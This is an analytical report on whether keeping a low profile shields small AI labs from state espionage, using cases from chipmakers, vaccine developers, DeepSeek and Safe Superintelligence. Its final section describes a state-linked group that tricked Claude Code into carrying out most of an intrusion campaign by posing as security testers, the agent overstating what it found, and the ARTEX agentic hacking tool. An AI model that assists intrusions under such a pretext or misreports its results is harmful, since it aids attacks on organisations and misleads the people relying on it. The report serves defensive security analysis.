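Press accounts of the Taiwanese cases name the companies accused of poaching but not the engineers' employers. Some of the engineers may have worked for TSMC, which is based in Hsinchu, but the city has many other chip firms. The engineers in the 2026 cases worked in chip design, AI, visual inspection and related fields, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The firms under investigation included makers of phone chargers, power semiconductors and circuit-board production equipment. Such firms would have limited use for an expert in TSMC's most advanced processes and might well prefer someone from a smaller, specialized firm.

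The best-documented recruitment drive in the chip industry focused on a famous employer, ASML. According to Reuters, a secret government project in Shenzhen built a prototype of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names even inside the laboratory. China's wider drive to attract chip experts from abroad, launched in 2019, offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Two current ASML employees told Reuters that recruiters from Huawei, which helps coordinate the Shenzhen project, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

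ASML was the only company that had mastered the technology, so its fame is not needed to explain why the project wanted its engineers.

Large employers would also account for most known cases if recruiters ignored how well known a company was. Suppose one company has 50,000 staff and 100 specialist firms have 100 each. If recruiters approach one person in 1,000 everywhere, they will contact 50 people at the large company and ten at the specialists combined. A typical specialist would have about a 10% chance of receiving any approach, and would be safer than the large company only because it had fewer staff.

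Most of the engineers whose employers are known came from leading companies, but this doesn't show that people at less famous companies are less likely to be approached. The Taiwanese cases might have helped answer that question if the authorities had named the employers.

### Why attackers go after obscure firms

One explanation for spying on small chip firms is that a state trying to build a complicated product has to master every part of it, so its spies seek out the companies that make each part. The other is that small firms offer a route into large ones. The difference matters to a small AI lab, which has something valuable of its own but may be of little use for reaching anyone else.

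Both motives seem to have been present in a hacking campaign by Xu's colleagues in Jiangsu. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders* sets out the charges, which are allegations. From 2010 to 2015, hackers working for the Jiangsu branch sought the technology behind an airliner engine that a French and an American company were developing together. They broke into the French company and into makers of the engine's parts in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop a similar engine at the time and would have needed to know how to make those parts.

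The same hackers broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine manufacturer in Los Angeles. They wanted its data, but they also used its website as a "watering hole" to infect visitors' computers. According to Reuters' *US charges Chinese intelligence officers for jet engine data hack* (2018), the indictment identified only Capstone out of more than a dozen targets, so outsiders can't check how obscure the rest were.

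In the Taiwanese phishing campaigns, the intruders clearly used hijacked university accounts to reach chip companies. They may have targeted the chemical supplier to copy its products or processes, or to use its emails to deceive the chipmakers that bought from it. Knowing what they did after getting in would help settle the question, but TeamT5's published remarks describe only the phishing.

Technical need explains more of the known cases. It accounts for the attacks on parts makers and for much of the recruitment, since a new employer gains an engineer's knowledge without access to anyone's network. The Shenzhen project also shows how an attacker can learn which suppliers matter, because anyone trying to copy a machine will discover what is missing and can then find out who makes it. The project's prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers had struggled to obtain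 optical systems as good as those from Carl Zeiss, one of ASML's key suppliers.

Proofpoint did not say what UNK_DropPitch wanted from the investment analysts it targeted, but such analysts often know which small companies an industry depends on. An intelligence service that read their files might learn of suppliers that had never appeared in the news.

### What carries over to an AI lab

A chemical recipe stolen from a small chip supplier is useful only to someone who can carry out the other steps of making chips. Even with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, the Shenzhen prototype had not produced a working chip by December 2025, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. Model weights stolen from a small frontier developer would work as soon as the thief had computers to run them on. If suspected state groups are willing to attack suppliers of single components,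 they would have a stronger reason to attack a little-known lab with a complete frontier model.

A small AI lab that sells nothing may be harder to find than a supplier to the chip industry. The supplier's customers know what it makes, and engineers copying their products may discover it when they need a part that only it provides. The lab has no customers, and a Chinese company trying to build a similar model won't need a part from it. The lab could still be worth more to a thief than a chemical supplier.

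However, investors and computing providers know something about the lab. An investor who has compared several AI start-ups may have notes on how good each one's models are, much as a chip analyst knows the strengths of different suppliers. An attacker could use those notes to find the lab, so its concealment depends partly on the security of outsiders it doesn't control.

The risk of being attacked as a route into a larger company mostly affects an AI lab's suppliers, since competing labs have little reason to give each other access to their networks.

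The recruitment cases apply most directly to algorithmic secrets. A thief who wants model weights needs an insider with access to them, and at a small lab that person may not be a well-known researcher. A low profile should help most against slow personal approaches like Xu's.

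## Before-and-after cases: firms whose work suddenly became known

Famous firms tend to be larger, richer or more capable than obscure ones, so it is hard to tell whether fame or one of these other traits attracts attackers. Following one firm through a sudden announcement avoids much of this problem. A week after the news, the firm has nearly the same staff, network and defences as a week before, but far more outsiders know what it is working on. In the formula n × c × s, the announcement raises n and should not change s, so if attacks follow quickly, the most likely reason is that the attackers have just learned about the firm.

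The comparison can still mislead. Whatever prompted the announcement may also have made the work more valuable, which raises c. People may also watch a newly famous firm more closely, so more of the attacks on it are recorded. A better test would add a second firm doing the same work in secret, but the public record contains no such firm. The closest cases are vaccine developers in early 2020 and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025.

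### Vaccine developers in early 2020

The 2020 indictment of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, which also covers the British AI firm, gives dates for their interest in coronavirus research. The US Department of Justice alleges that Li did the following:

- On 25 and 27 January, he searched for vulnerabilities at a Maryland biotech firm that had announced "less than a week earlier" that it was researching a potential vaccine.
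- On 27 January, he conducted reconnaissance on the network of a Massachusetts biotech firm "publicly known" to be researching one.
- On 1 February, he looked for weaknesses at a California biotech firm, a day after it announced work on antiviral drugs.
- On 12 May, he did the same at a California company known to be developing test kits.

Prosecutors did not name the firms. Moderna, based in Massachusetts, confirmed that the FBI had told it about suspected reconnaissance by these hackers, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2020). Reuters also suggested that Novavax could be the Maryland firm and Gilead Sciences the Californian one. China's foreign ministry called the accusation about Moderna "baseless".

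The dates are consistent with the Maryland firm being Novavax. *Novavax developing nanoparticle vaccine for Wuhan coronavirus* (Fitzhugh, 2020) reported the company's vaccine work on 21 January, and Novavax shares rose sharply that day, according to *Moderna, Novavax among biotechs working on novel virus* (BioCentury, 2020). Li's first recorded search at the Maryland firm came four days later.

Novavax had not looked like an obvious target. Science's *Will a Small, Long-Shot U.S. Company End up Producing the Best Coronavirus...* (2020) describes a company with 166 employees that had failed two vaccine trials in less than three years and sold its factories to save cash. It was easy to find because its shares traded on a stock exchange, but outsiders learned from the announcement that it was working on something China also wanted. An AI developer's visibility likewise depends on whether outsiders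 know it is working on something a state attacker wants.

If the Maryland firm was Novavax, Li also targeted it before it had much to steal. The company ordered the gene for the virus's spike protein on 13 January but did not receive it until 3 February, a week after the second search. A thief might still have wanted its earlier work on vaccines against related coronaviruses. An AI start-up that announces plans for a frontier model could likewise attract attackers before it has trained one. Attackers who get in early can also come back later. Prosecutors say Li and Dong often returned to past victims, sometimes after years.

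#### Whether the timing was a coincidence

Li and Dong compromised hundreds of organisations and presumably probed many more, so some of their probes would have followed announcements by chance. If Li had probed each biotech firm once a year on a random day, he would have had about a 1.6% chance (6/365) of probing a given firm within six days of its announcement. With monthly probes, the chance would have been about 20%. Prosecutors also chose which incidents to list, and a probe of a firm that had announced nothing would have been less relevant to a case about coronavirus research.

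Coincidence is still unlikely. The gap at the Californian firm was only one day, and the pair looked for victims on business news sites. They also allegedly reacted quickly to other news, targeting a pastor in Chengdu days after the provincial government banned his church.

An Associated Press story carried by the Canadian radio station CJME noted that the indictment does not accuse the hackers of obtaining coronavirus research. "Reconnaissance" can mean anything from checking a public website for flaws to looking for important accounts inside a network. The case therefore shows how the hackers chose targets, but not how well a small firm could withstand them.

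How quickly attackers can act on a firm's new visibility also depends on their method. Anyone can check a network for known flaws within hours of reading a news story. Recruiting an employee, as Xu Yanjun tried to do at GE, takes more than a year, so a newly visible lab would have much longer to prepare its staff for recruitment attempts.

#### Publicity and value rose together

In January 2020 a coronavirus vaccine was also quickly becoming more valuable. An FBI (2020) notice from May reported that some states had moved hacking resources to the health sector, probably because of the pandemic. It also warned that organisations rushing to develop products might neglect security, so s may have risen too.

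Suppose that before the outbreak a small vaccine firm had n = 0.3, c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, for a yearly risk of 0.015. After its announcement, n rises to 1 and c to 0.9 while s is unchanged, so the risk is 0.45. Publicity accounts for a factor of only about 3.3 in this 30-fold increase, and the attacker's greater interest in vaccines accounts for a factor of nine.

Novavax's dates give a rough way to separate the effect of publicity from that of the outbreak and the vaccine work itself. From 13 to 21 January, the outbreak was under way and the company was already working on a vaccine, but the trade press had not yet reported its plans. Prosecutors list no searches by the hackers of the Maryland firm's network in those eight days, and searches on two of the next six. This pattern is consistent with publicity mattering, but eight days without a search could easily occur by chance.

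The FBI and CISA's *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations* advised research organisations to assume that press attention would bring "increased interest and cyber activity". The FBI was investigating intrusions at such organisations at the time, so the advice may have drawn on cases that the FBI never published.

#### Russian and North Korean campaigns

In July 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in its *Advisory* (2020) that APT29, a group it considered almost certainly part of Russian intelligence, had targeted vaccine organisations in Canada, the United States and Britain throughout 2020. The agency did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't tell how many were small.

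Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) describes attacks by one Russian and two North Korean groups on seven prominent companies, most of them vaccine makers with candidates in clinical trials. The Russian group tried to guess passwords in bulk. One North Korean group sent fake job descriptions, and the other posed as the World Health Organization. Microsoft says its products blocked most of the attempts.

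The Reuters report *North Korea-linked hackers targeted J&J, Novavax in hunt for COVID research* (Satter and Stubbs, 2020) describes how suspected North Korean hackers used fake login pages to try to break into at least nine health organisations from September 2020. The named targets included Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, but also small developers such as Novavax and several South Korean firms. One of the South Korean firms, Genexine, knew of a fake login page but had recorded no direct attacks on its staff. Reuters could not determine whether any attempt succeeded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of companies involved in vaccine development* (2020), the hackers also approached employees on LinkedIn and WhatsApp.

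By then Novavax was no longer obscure or very small. By early November it had hired more than 300 people and was due to receive up to $2 billion from the US government and a nonprofit. The September attacks are weak evidence about the effect of visibility alone, because the company's size, funding and probably its defences had also changed since January.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at much lower cost, on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, DeepSeek's app had become the most popular free app in the US App Store (TechRadar, *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack*), and US share prices had fallen sharply.

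Most of the attacks that month were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic so that real users can't reach it. The fullest account comes from XLab, a Chinese security company, through two articles in the state newspaper Global Times. *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) covers events up to 28 January, and *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) covers 30 January. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) gives the observations of NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company. The dates below are in Beijing time.

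| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3–13 January | XLab saw suspected denial-of-service attacks on five days |
| 20 January | DeepSeek released R1; NSFOCUS recorded a first wave of attacks on the chat service late that evening |
| 22–26 January | XLab saw further attacks; NSFOCUS recorded three waves on 25 and 26 January |
| 27–28 January | Attacks surged; DeepSeek announced the attacks just after midnight (still 27 January in Europe and the US) and limited registrations; password guessing began at 03:00 |
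| 30 January | Two botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, joined in; XLab saw over 100 times as many attack commands as on 28 January |

The attacks disrupted DeepSeek but did not shut it down. Registered users could still log in on 27 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025). NSFOCUS found that the developer interface was still unavailable the next evening.

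#### Who was behind the attacks

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not say who they were or what kind of attack it faced.

NSFOCUS, which sells protection against such attacks, thought a professional team was probably responsible, partly because the attackers quickly followed DeepSeek to a new internet address. But this took little skill, because anyone who looked up DeepSeek's website would have found the new address. XLab traced the password guessing to US addresses, half of which belonged to VPNs, which hide a user's location. The two botnets are for hire, and each attacks more than 100 targets on an average day. A state, a competitor or an individual with a grudge could have paid for them.

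The attacks also had little to do with stealing a model. Flooding a service with traffic doesn't copy any data from it, and DeepSeek had already published R1's weights. The password guessing could have been an attempt at theft, but XLab didn't specify in its published remarks whether the accounts belonged to customers or employees. DeepSeek's unpublished methods and user data would still have been worth stealing.

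#### Attacks before the release

If XLab is right, the attacks began more than two weeks before R1 came out, so the release can't explain the earliest ones. DeepSeek had released its previous large model, V3, in late December, and may have started to attract attackers then.

The early traffic may also not have been an attack. XLab described it as "suspected", and this type of attack imitates ordinary users, so growth in real users could look similar. XLab's account also changed. On 29 January, Global Times reported that the early attacks consisted of this imitation traffic, but a day later it quoted an XLab expert as saying that the first attacks bounced traffic off other people's servers. NSFOCUS reported nothing before the day of R1's release.

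Both companies agree that attacks continued and intensified in the week after the release. That suggests fame attracted attackers, but DeepSeek was also gaining users rapidly, which made its service a more rewarding target. A lab with no public product would have no service for these attackers to flood, however famous it became.

Fame also led to closer scrutiny of DeepSeek's defences. According to a timeline by the security company ANY.RUN, another security company, Wiz, reported on 28 January that a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories and access keys had leaked. The leak was probably unrelated to the attacks. If the weakness existed before R1, DeepSeek had been like Florêncio and Herley's badly protected internet users, who come to no harm as long as nobody looks for their weaknesses.

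### What may have happened before the announcements

We can conclude that obscurity had been protecting these firms only if we know that attackers had left them alone beforehand. For the vaccine firms, the only evidence of this is that prosecutors listed no earlier attempts. Li and Dong had been active for more than ten years, but the private sector had not been tracking their group as an organised threat, according to John Demers, a senior US official, in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference*, so earlier searches could easily have gone unnoticed.

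Moderna, though, learned of the January 2020 reconnaissance from the FBI, which suggests that investigators found it by tracking the hackers. Closer monitoring by newly famous firms therefore probably doesn't explain why it is on record.

The pair were also interested in medical research before the pandemic. In October 2018, Li allegedly planted web shells at a US government biomedical research agency in Maryland. In February and March 2019, the pair allegedly took data on anti-infective drugs from a Massachusetts pharmaceutical company and 105 gigabytes of data from a Californian one, including the design of a treatment for a common chronic disease. The announcements of January 2020 gave them new companies to look up in an industry that was already a target.

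Some attackers may already be inside a firm when it makes its announcement. APT29 scans widely for vulnerable systems and gains access to many that have no immediate intelligence value, according to the British advisory quoted in TechTarget's *Russian Hackers Target COVID-19 Vaccine Developers with Cyberattacks*. The group may keep the stolen logins in case those systems "become more relevant". A later warning about Russian intelligence, reported in UK Defence Journal's *Russian intelligence poses threat with cyber campaign*, similarly describes organisations with unpatched software as "targets of opportunity".

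Ordinary criminals get into many firms too. BitSight, which rates organisations' security, examined 17 companies involved in vaccine research, with workforces ranging from fewer than 200 people to more than 200,000. HIPAA Journal reports that eight of them had computers in a botnet at some point in the previous year.

An attacker could therefore break into an unknown AI lab, take nothing for a year, and then steal its weights within hours of the lab announcing its model, because the announcement gave the attacker a reason to use an old password. Before announcing a model, a lab would do well to search its network for intruders and replace its passwords and access keys.

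The evidence that low visibility can end within days is much stronger, since Li's searches came within a week of one announcement and a day after another. In the earlier worked example, an announcement in the first year would raise the small lab's yearly risk of theft from 0.135 to 0.45, well above the prominent lab's. Strong defences take far longer than a week to build, so a lab that starts on them only once it is famous will face new attackers before they are ready. A lab can prepare for a planned launch, but a leak could make it visible just as quickly and without warning.

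## Case study: AI labs that keep a low profile

The vaccine developers and DeepSeek became visible by announcing their work. Some AI labs try to avoid this by announcing almost nothing. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI's case shows which facts a small lab can and can't keep from outsiders. It can't show whether obscurity works, because SSI is well known despite its secrecy.

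### Safe Superintelligence since 2025

Israel Hayom (March 2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks phone and Wi-Fi signals, before entering the offices. The website contained little more than a 223-word mission statement. CTech's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* adds that SSI had no logo, no product and no sign at its Tel Aviv office, and that many staff worked from home.

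By late 2026 the company was larger and much richer, but hardly more open. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its staff at over 50 in August. The chipmaker Nvidia had invested in July. Neither company disclosed the amount, which Globes estimated at about $5 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecast from autumn 2026, reports that the company had raised about $8 billion in total and had released no model, product or paper.

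Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SSI is a frontier developer. FutureSearch doesn't expect it to have a frontier-class model until around April 2031. Nvidia has seen some of SSI's research and credits the company with significant milestones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). But Nvidia owns part of SSI and supplies its chips, so it has reason to praise the company.

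For now, SSI's ideas may be worth more to a thief than its weights. Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb", meaning an approach unlike OpenAI's.

There appears to be no public report of a state attack on SSI. This is weak evidence that SSI is secure, because a company that publishes nothing is unlikely to announce a break-in. Even OpenAI did not publicly disclose the theft from its staff forum for more than a year.

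### What the habits hide

Keeping the company's name off LinkedIn deprives phishers and recruiters of a ready-made staff list. Xu Yanjun's approach to an engineer at GE began on LinkedIn, and almost all the addresses in SweetSpecter's known campaigns appeared to be public. An unmarked office is harder to watch. The phone rule stops a candidate from recording a conversation or photographing a whiteboard, which lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. It doesn't make SSI less visible, and it would work just as well at a famous lab.

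Some of this information got out anyway. The CTech article that mentions the missing office sign also places the office in Midtown and names a recruit, Yair Carmon of Tel Aviv University. Safe Superintelligence lists Palo Alto and Tel Aviv as its locations on its own website. A spy who wanted the other names could look for AI researchers in those cities who had recently left well-known labs and stopped saying where they worked.

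SSI has been vaguer about its technical direction. Sutskever said the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Globes reports speculation that SSI has built a model whose weights change as it reads, so it keeps learning after training. Neither would help a competitor much, because Sutskever's description is too general to act on and the speculation may be wrong.

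Two other young labs have been more open:

- Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up with a $5 billion valuation, gave Fortune the names of six new "cofounders" and posed for a group photograph. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, it plans to build superintelligence with the methods that Google DeepMind used for its game-playing systems.
- Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched with 20 former OpenAI employees, as well as people from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Character AI, according to Sherwood News. In a joint announcement with the lab, NVIDIA described plans for at least a gigawatt of computing systems and wider access to open models.

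A recruiter could get a list of people to approach at Ineffable Intelligence from a single magazine article, whereas making a similar list for SSI would take some research. That might spare SSI's junior staff a few approaches. It wouldn't protect Sutskever or Levy, and an intelligence service that wanted SSI's methods badly enough could do the research.

#### What SSI could never hide

Foreign observers knew of SSI from the start. Two days after its launch, The Washington Times (2024) quoted the company's spokeswoman denying rumours in the Russian media that Sutskever was negotiating with a Russian bank. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever had told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Fortune (2025), he expected governments to want the technology so intensely that the scientists would need protection.

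The lab also depends on his fame for funding. Israel Hayom describes him as the main reason venture capitalists invested, and CTech calls the whole company a $2 billion wager on one man. A lab that needs billions of dollars must usually persuade investors, who are more likely to back someone they have heard of. The alternative is a wealthy parent company, such as the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek and let it develop large models without seeking money from Silicon Valley investors. Few small developers have such a backer, so a lab that is both unknown and at the frontier is probably rare.

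Attackers know that SSI exists, so in the formula n × c × s, n depends only on whether they know it has something worth stealing. Suppose an intelligence service before July 2026 thought there was a 30% chance that SSI had anything valuable, and would attack only if it became convinced. With n = 0.3, and with c = 0.9 and s = 0.5 as in the earlier example of a small lab, the yearly risk would be about 0.135.

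Then SSI posted on X: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, called this the sentence that matters. It gave foreign intelligence services the one fact that SSI had been protecting through secrecy. If the post raised n to 0.8, the yearly risk would be 0.36, though these numbers are invented.

An intelligence service might also attack a lab without being sure the lab has anything valuable, much as Li Xiaoyu may have searched Novavax's network before the company had much to steal. Trying a few known software flaws takes so little effort that a 30% chance of finding something valuable could justify it.

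### When silence gives a secret away

The classic case of secrecy giving observers a clue involves Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a history of the Soviet nuclear programme.

In early 1942 Flyorov was serving in the air force near Voronezh. He went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to his discovery. The American journals contained no response and nothing else about nuclear fission, and the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made it secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

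Flyorov was right. American physicists had been withholding papers on fission since 1940 to keep them from Germany. But Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a possible bomb in autumn 1941, and it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter influenced the government's decision later in 1942 to resume nuclear research. The case is good evidence that an expert can infer a secret project from missing publications, but weaker evidence that a state will act on that inference alone.

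Flyorov noticed the gap because he knew who should have been publishing. A rough calculation shows how much he could infer from their silence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a research team has joined a secret project. Each member has an 80% chance of publishing nothing for a year if the team has joined, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. One silent member raises the probability that the team has joined to about 30%, two raise it to 77% and three to 96%, assuming that members who haven't joined a project go quiet independently of one another.

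Silence is a much weaker clue in AI today, because many researchers' employers keep them from publishing much. If the chance of an innocent silence is 50% instead of 10%, three silent members raise the probability only to about 18%. A small lab therefore has less to fear from this kind of inference than the wartime physicists did. It stands out more if its researchers used to publish a lot and all stopped when they joined.

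The lab could let its researchers keep publishing work that reveals nothing important. This would leave a smaller gap in their publication records, but it would also keep their names public. The choice matters little for SSI, whose founders announced that they were starting a secretive lab to build superintelligence.

### How outsiders learn what a lab can do

An attacker who knows about a lab still has to judge what its models can do. Several kinds of events make that easier to judge, and the lab controls the timing of only some of them.

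| Event | What outsiders can learn | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | What the model can do, by testing it | The lab |
| Benchmark score | How the model compares with others on the same test | The lab, until outsiders can run the model |
| Fundraising | How much the lab can spend, and that investors think its work is promising | The lab and its investors |
| Compute purchase | Roughly how large a model the lab could train | The lab and its supplier |
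| Government testing | That officials think the model might be dangerous | Often the government |
| Legal filing | Names and sums of money, and in a lawsuit sometimes a description of the technology | Mostly courts and regulators |

SSI had supplied no evidence of the first two kinds by autumn 2026, but it couldn't avoid the next two. A lab with no product has no revenue, so it depends on investors, and large investors expect to see its research. According to NVIDIA (2026), it entered the partnership after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Some people at Nvidia therefore know what SSI is working on, and an attacker could steal that knowledge without breaching SSI itself. Gross, who left for Meta in 2025, presumably took some of that knowledge with him.

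Investors can also reveal a lab's plans. In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would launch its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, posted that he had just received access to what he called the year's most important model. He did not name its maker.

A day later, the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 connected these hints with a rumour that a lab outside the top group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, and suggested that the lab was SSI. Its article, *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?"), appeared on one of China's large news portals, where an intelligence analyst in Beijing could easily have read it.

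But no launch followed, so anyone who had relied on the hints would have been wrong about the date, and possibly about which lab Casado meant. An intelligence service can use such rumours to decide where to look, but it would need better information before committing a skilled team. False rumours, like Herley's phantom targets, could even help a quiet lab a little.

Government testing can reveal more than a lab intended. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. A foreign service that heard of such a request would learn that American officials took the model seriously, which is more persuasive than a company's claims about its own model. If officials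 publicly restricted a model from an unknown lab, the lab would immediately lose its obscurity.

#### No product, no outputs to copy

SSI's low profile gives it one clear advantage. SSI sells nothing, so the Chinese companies named in the US distillation advisory have no outputs of its models to copy.

SSI has this protection despite its worldwide fame because it doesn't sell access to a model. An obscure start-up that sold access to an equally good model would not have it. The protection isn't complete. Globes reports a claim that people close to Sutskever were already testing a model, and anyone who gained access to a tester's account could copy some outputs. However, a lab with a few dozen testers should notice if one account requested billions of tokens.

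The protection will end if SSI releases something. FutureSearch estimates a 21% chance that SSI's first public offering by the end of 2028 will be a hosted model or a service for developers, and a 42% chance that SSI will show the public nothing by then.

### Disclosure duties that depend on revenue

Laws could force a low-profile lab to reveal more, but the main American ones place their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

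| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when releasing a new frontier model | All covered developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | All covered developers |
| Not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks | All covered developers |
| Publish a safety framework, including how the developer secures unreleased weights | Only those above $500 million |
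| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments when releasing a model | Only those above $500 million |
| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally | Only those above $500 million |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Only those above $500 million |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework. It allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

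SSI had no revenue in July 2026, so it was far below the threshold, and it had released no model to report on. It could still be a covered developer. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second, so 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $83 million. SSI's first funding round, $1 billion in September 2024, could have paid for this 12 times over. An attacker can make the same calculation, so a lab's fundraising reveals that it could train a very large model, even if the law doesn't require it to disclose whether it has.

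SB 53 would not necessarily bring a theft to light either. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, whether the developer is large or small. If an intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably have nothing to report under the law.

Because the revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, a little-known research division inside a large telephone company would fall under the full rules, while an independent lab with an equally capable model and no customers would not. The law thus lets a lab like SSI say very little, but the public also never learns how the lab protects its weights.

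### What a lab gives up by staying unnoticed

A lab that nobody has heard of is also unlikely to be warned of an attack. OpenAI learned of the SweetSpecter campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails go out. The source had to recognise the group, realise that the recipients worked at OpenAI and know whom to contact there.

An obscure lab that keeps its staff off LinkedIn makes them harder for attackers to find, but it could easily miss a security company's warning. Some of the malicious emails went to personal addresses, which don't show where the recipient works. If the recipient was a researcher who had never named an employer online, a security company that saw the email might not know which lab to warn.

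OpenAI also learned some of what its attackers were trying to do from their use of ChatGPT, an advantage that a lab without a product can't have. While examining the infrastructure behind the campaign, it found that the group was using ChatGPT accounts for tasks such as researching software flaws and rewording a fake job offer, and it closed the accounts.

Outsiders also uncovered the reconnaissance at Moderna, the intruders at NXP and the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models. All three companies were well known when they were warned, which fits the idea that more visible companies get more help. But warnings to obscure companies would rarely make the news, and nobody has published a count of which companies receive warnings.

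Outsiders also look for weaknesses at companies they have heard of. Wiz's report on DeepSeek's leaking database embarrassed the company, but a foreign intelligence service could have found the same database and told nobody. Security reviewers have assessed OpenAI and Anthropic, and journalists have written about the results. An unknown lab can pay for its own review, but without outside pressure the review is easier to postpone.

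These disadvantages apply less to SSI than to an unknown lab. The US government and the security industry almost certainly know about a company with a $32 billion valuation and Nvidia as an investor. Unlike a lab that hides its existence, SSI can therefore expect a warning if someone sees an attack on it, even if it hides its methods and most of its staff.

That lab could still get most of this help without becoming famous. It could privately give the FBI and a security company the names of its staff and a number to call. This carries some risk, because government files can be stolen too, as those of the Office of Personnel Management were. Suppose early warnings cut the small lab's s from 0.5 to 0.35, but the extra people who know about the lab raise n from 0.3 to 0.35. Its yearly risk would fall from 0.135 to about 0.11. If attackers had already found the lab, so that n was 1, the warnings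 would cut the risk more, from 0.45 to about 0.32.

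## Reports of automated attacks: whether low visibility still protects

Much of the case for low visibility depends on state attackers having too few skilled people to pursue every target. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work in some break-ins. A state that needs fewer people per target could attack firms it used to pass over and search harder for firms it had not noticed.

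### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

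Human operators chose and entered the targets, though, and Claude then examined several organisations' networks in parallel. The initial targets included major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any were obscure.

The group saved labour after making that choice. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes.

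The attackers still had to check Claude's results because it often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group had tricked Claude into helping by posing as security testers, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the deception, and Anthropic banned the accounts. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so the AI's share of the whole espionage effort was probably below 80–90%.

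This evidence is more than a year old, and newer models may need less checking.

### ARTEX and the official warnings of 2026

Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 used ARTEX, an open-source tool released that July. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents split it into steps, run hacking tools and decide what to try next. ARTEX's developer said it was for authorised security testing.

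ARTEX works with many AI models. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which are cheap and showed no obvious guardrails against this use. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers also have no provider that could close their account, as Anthropic did.

The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

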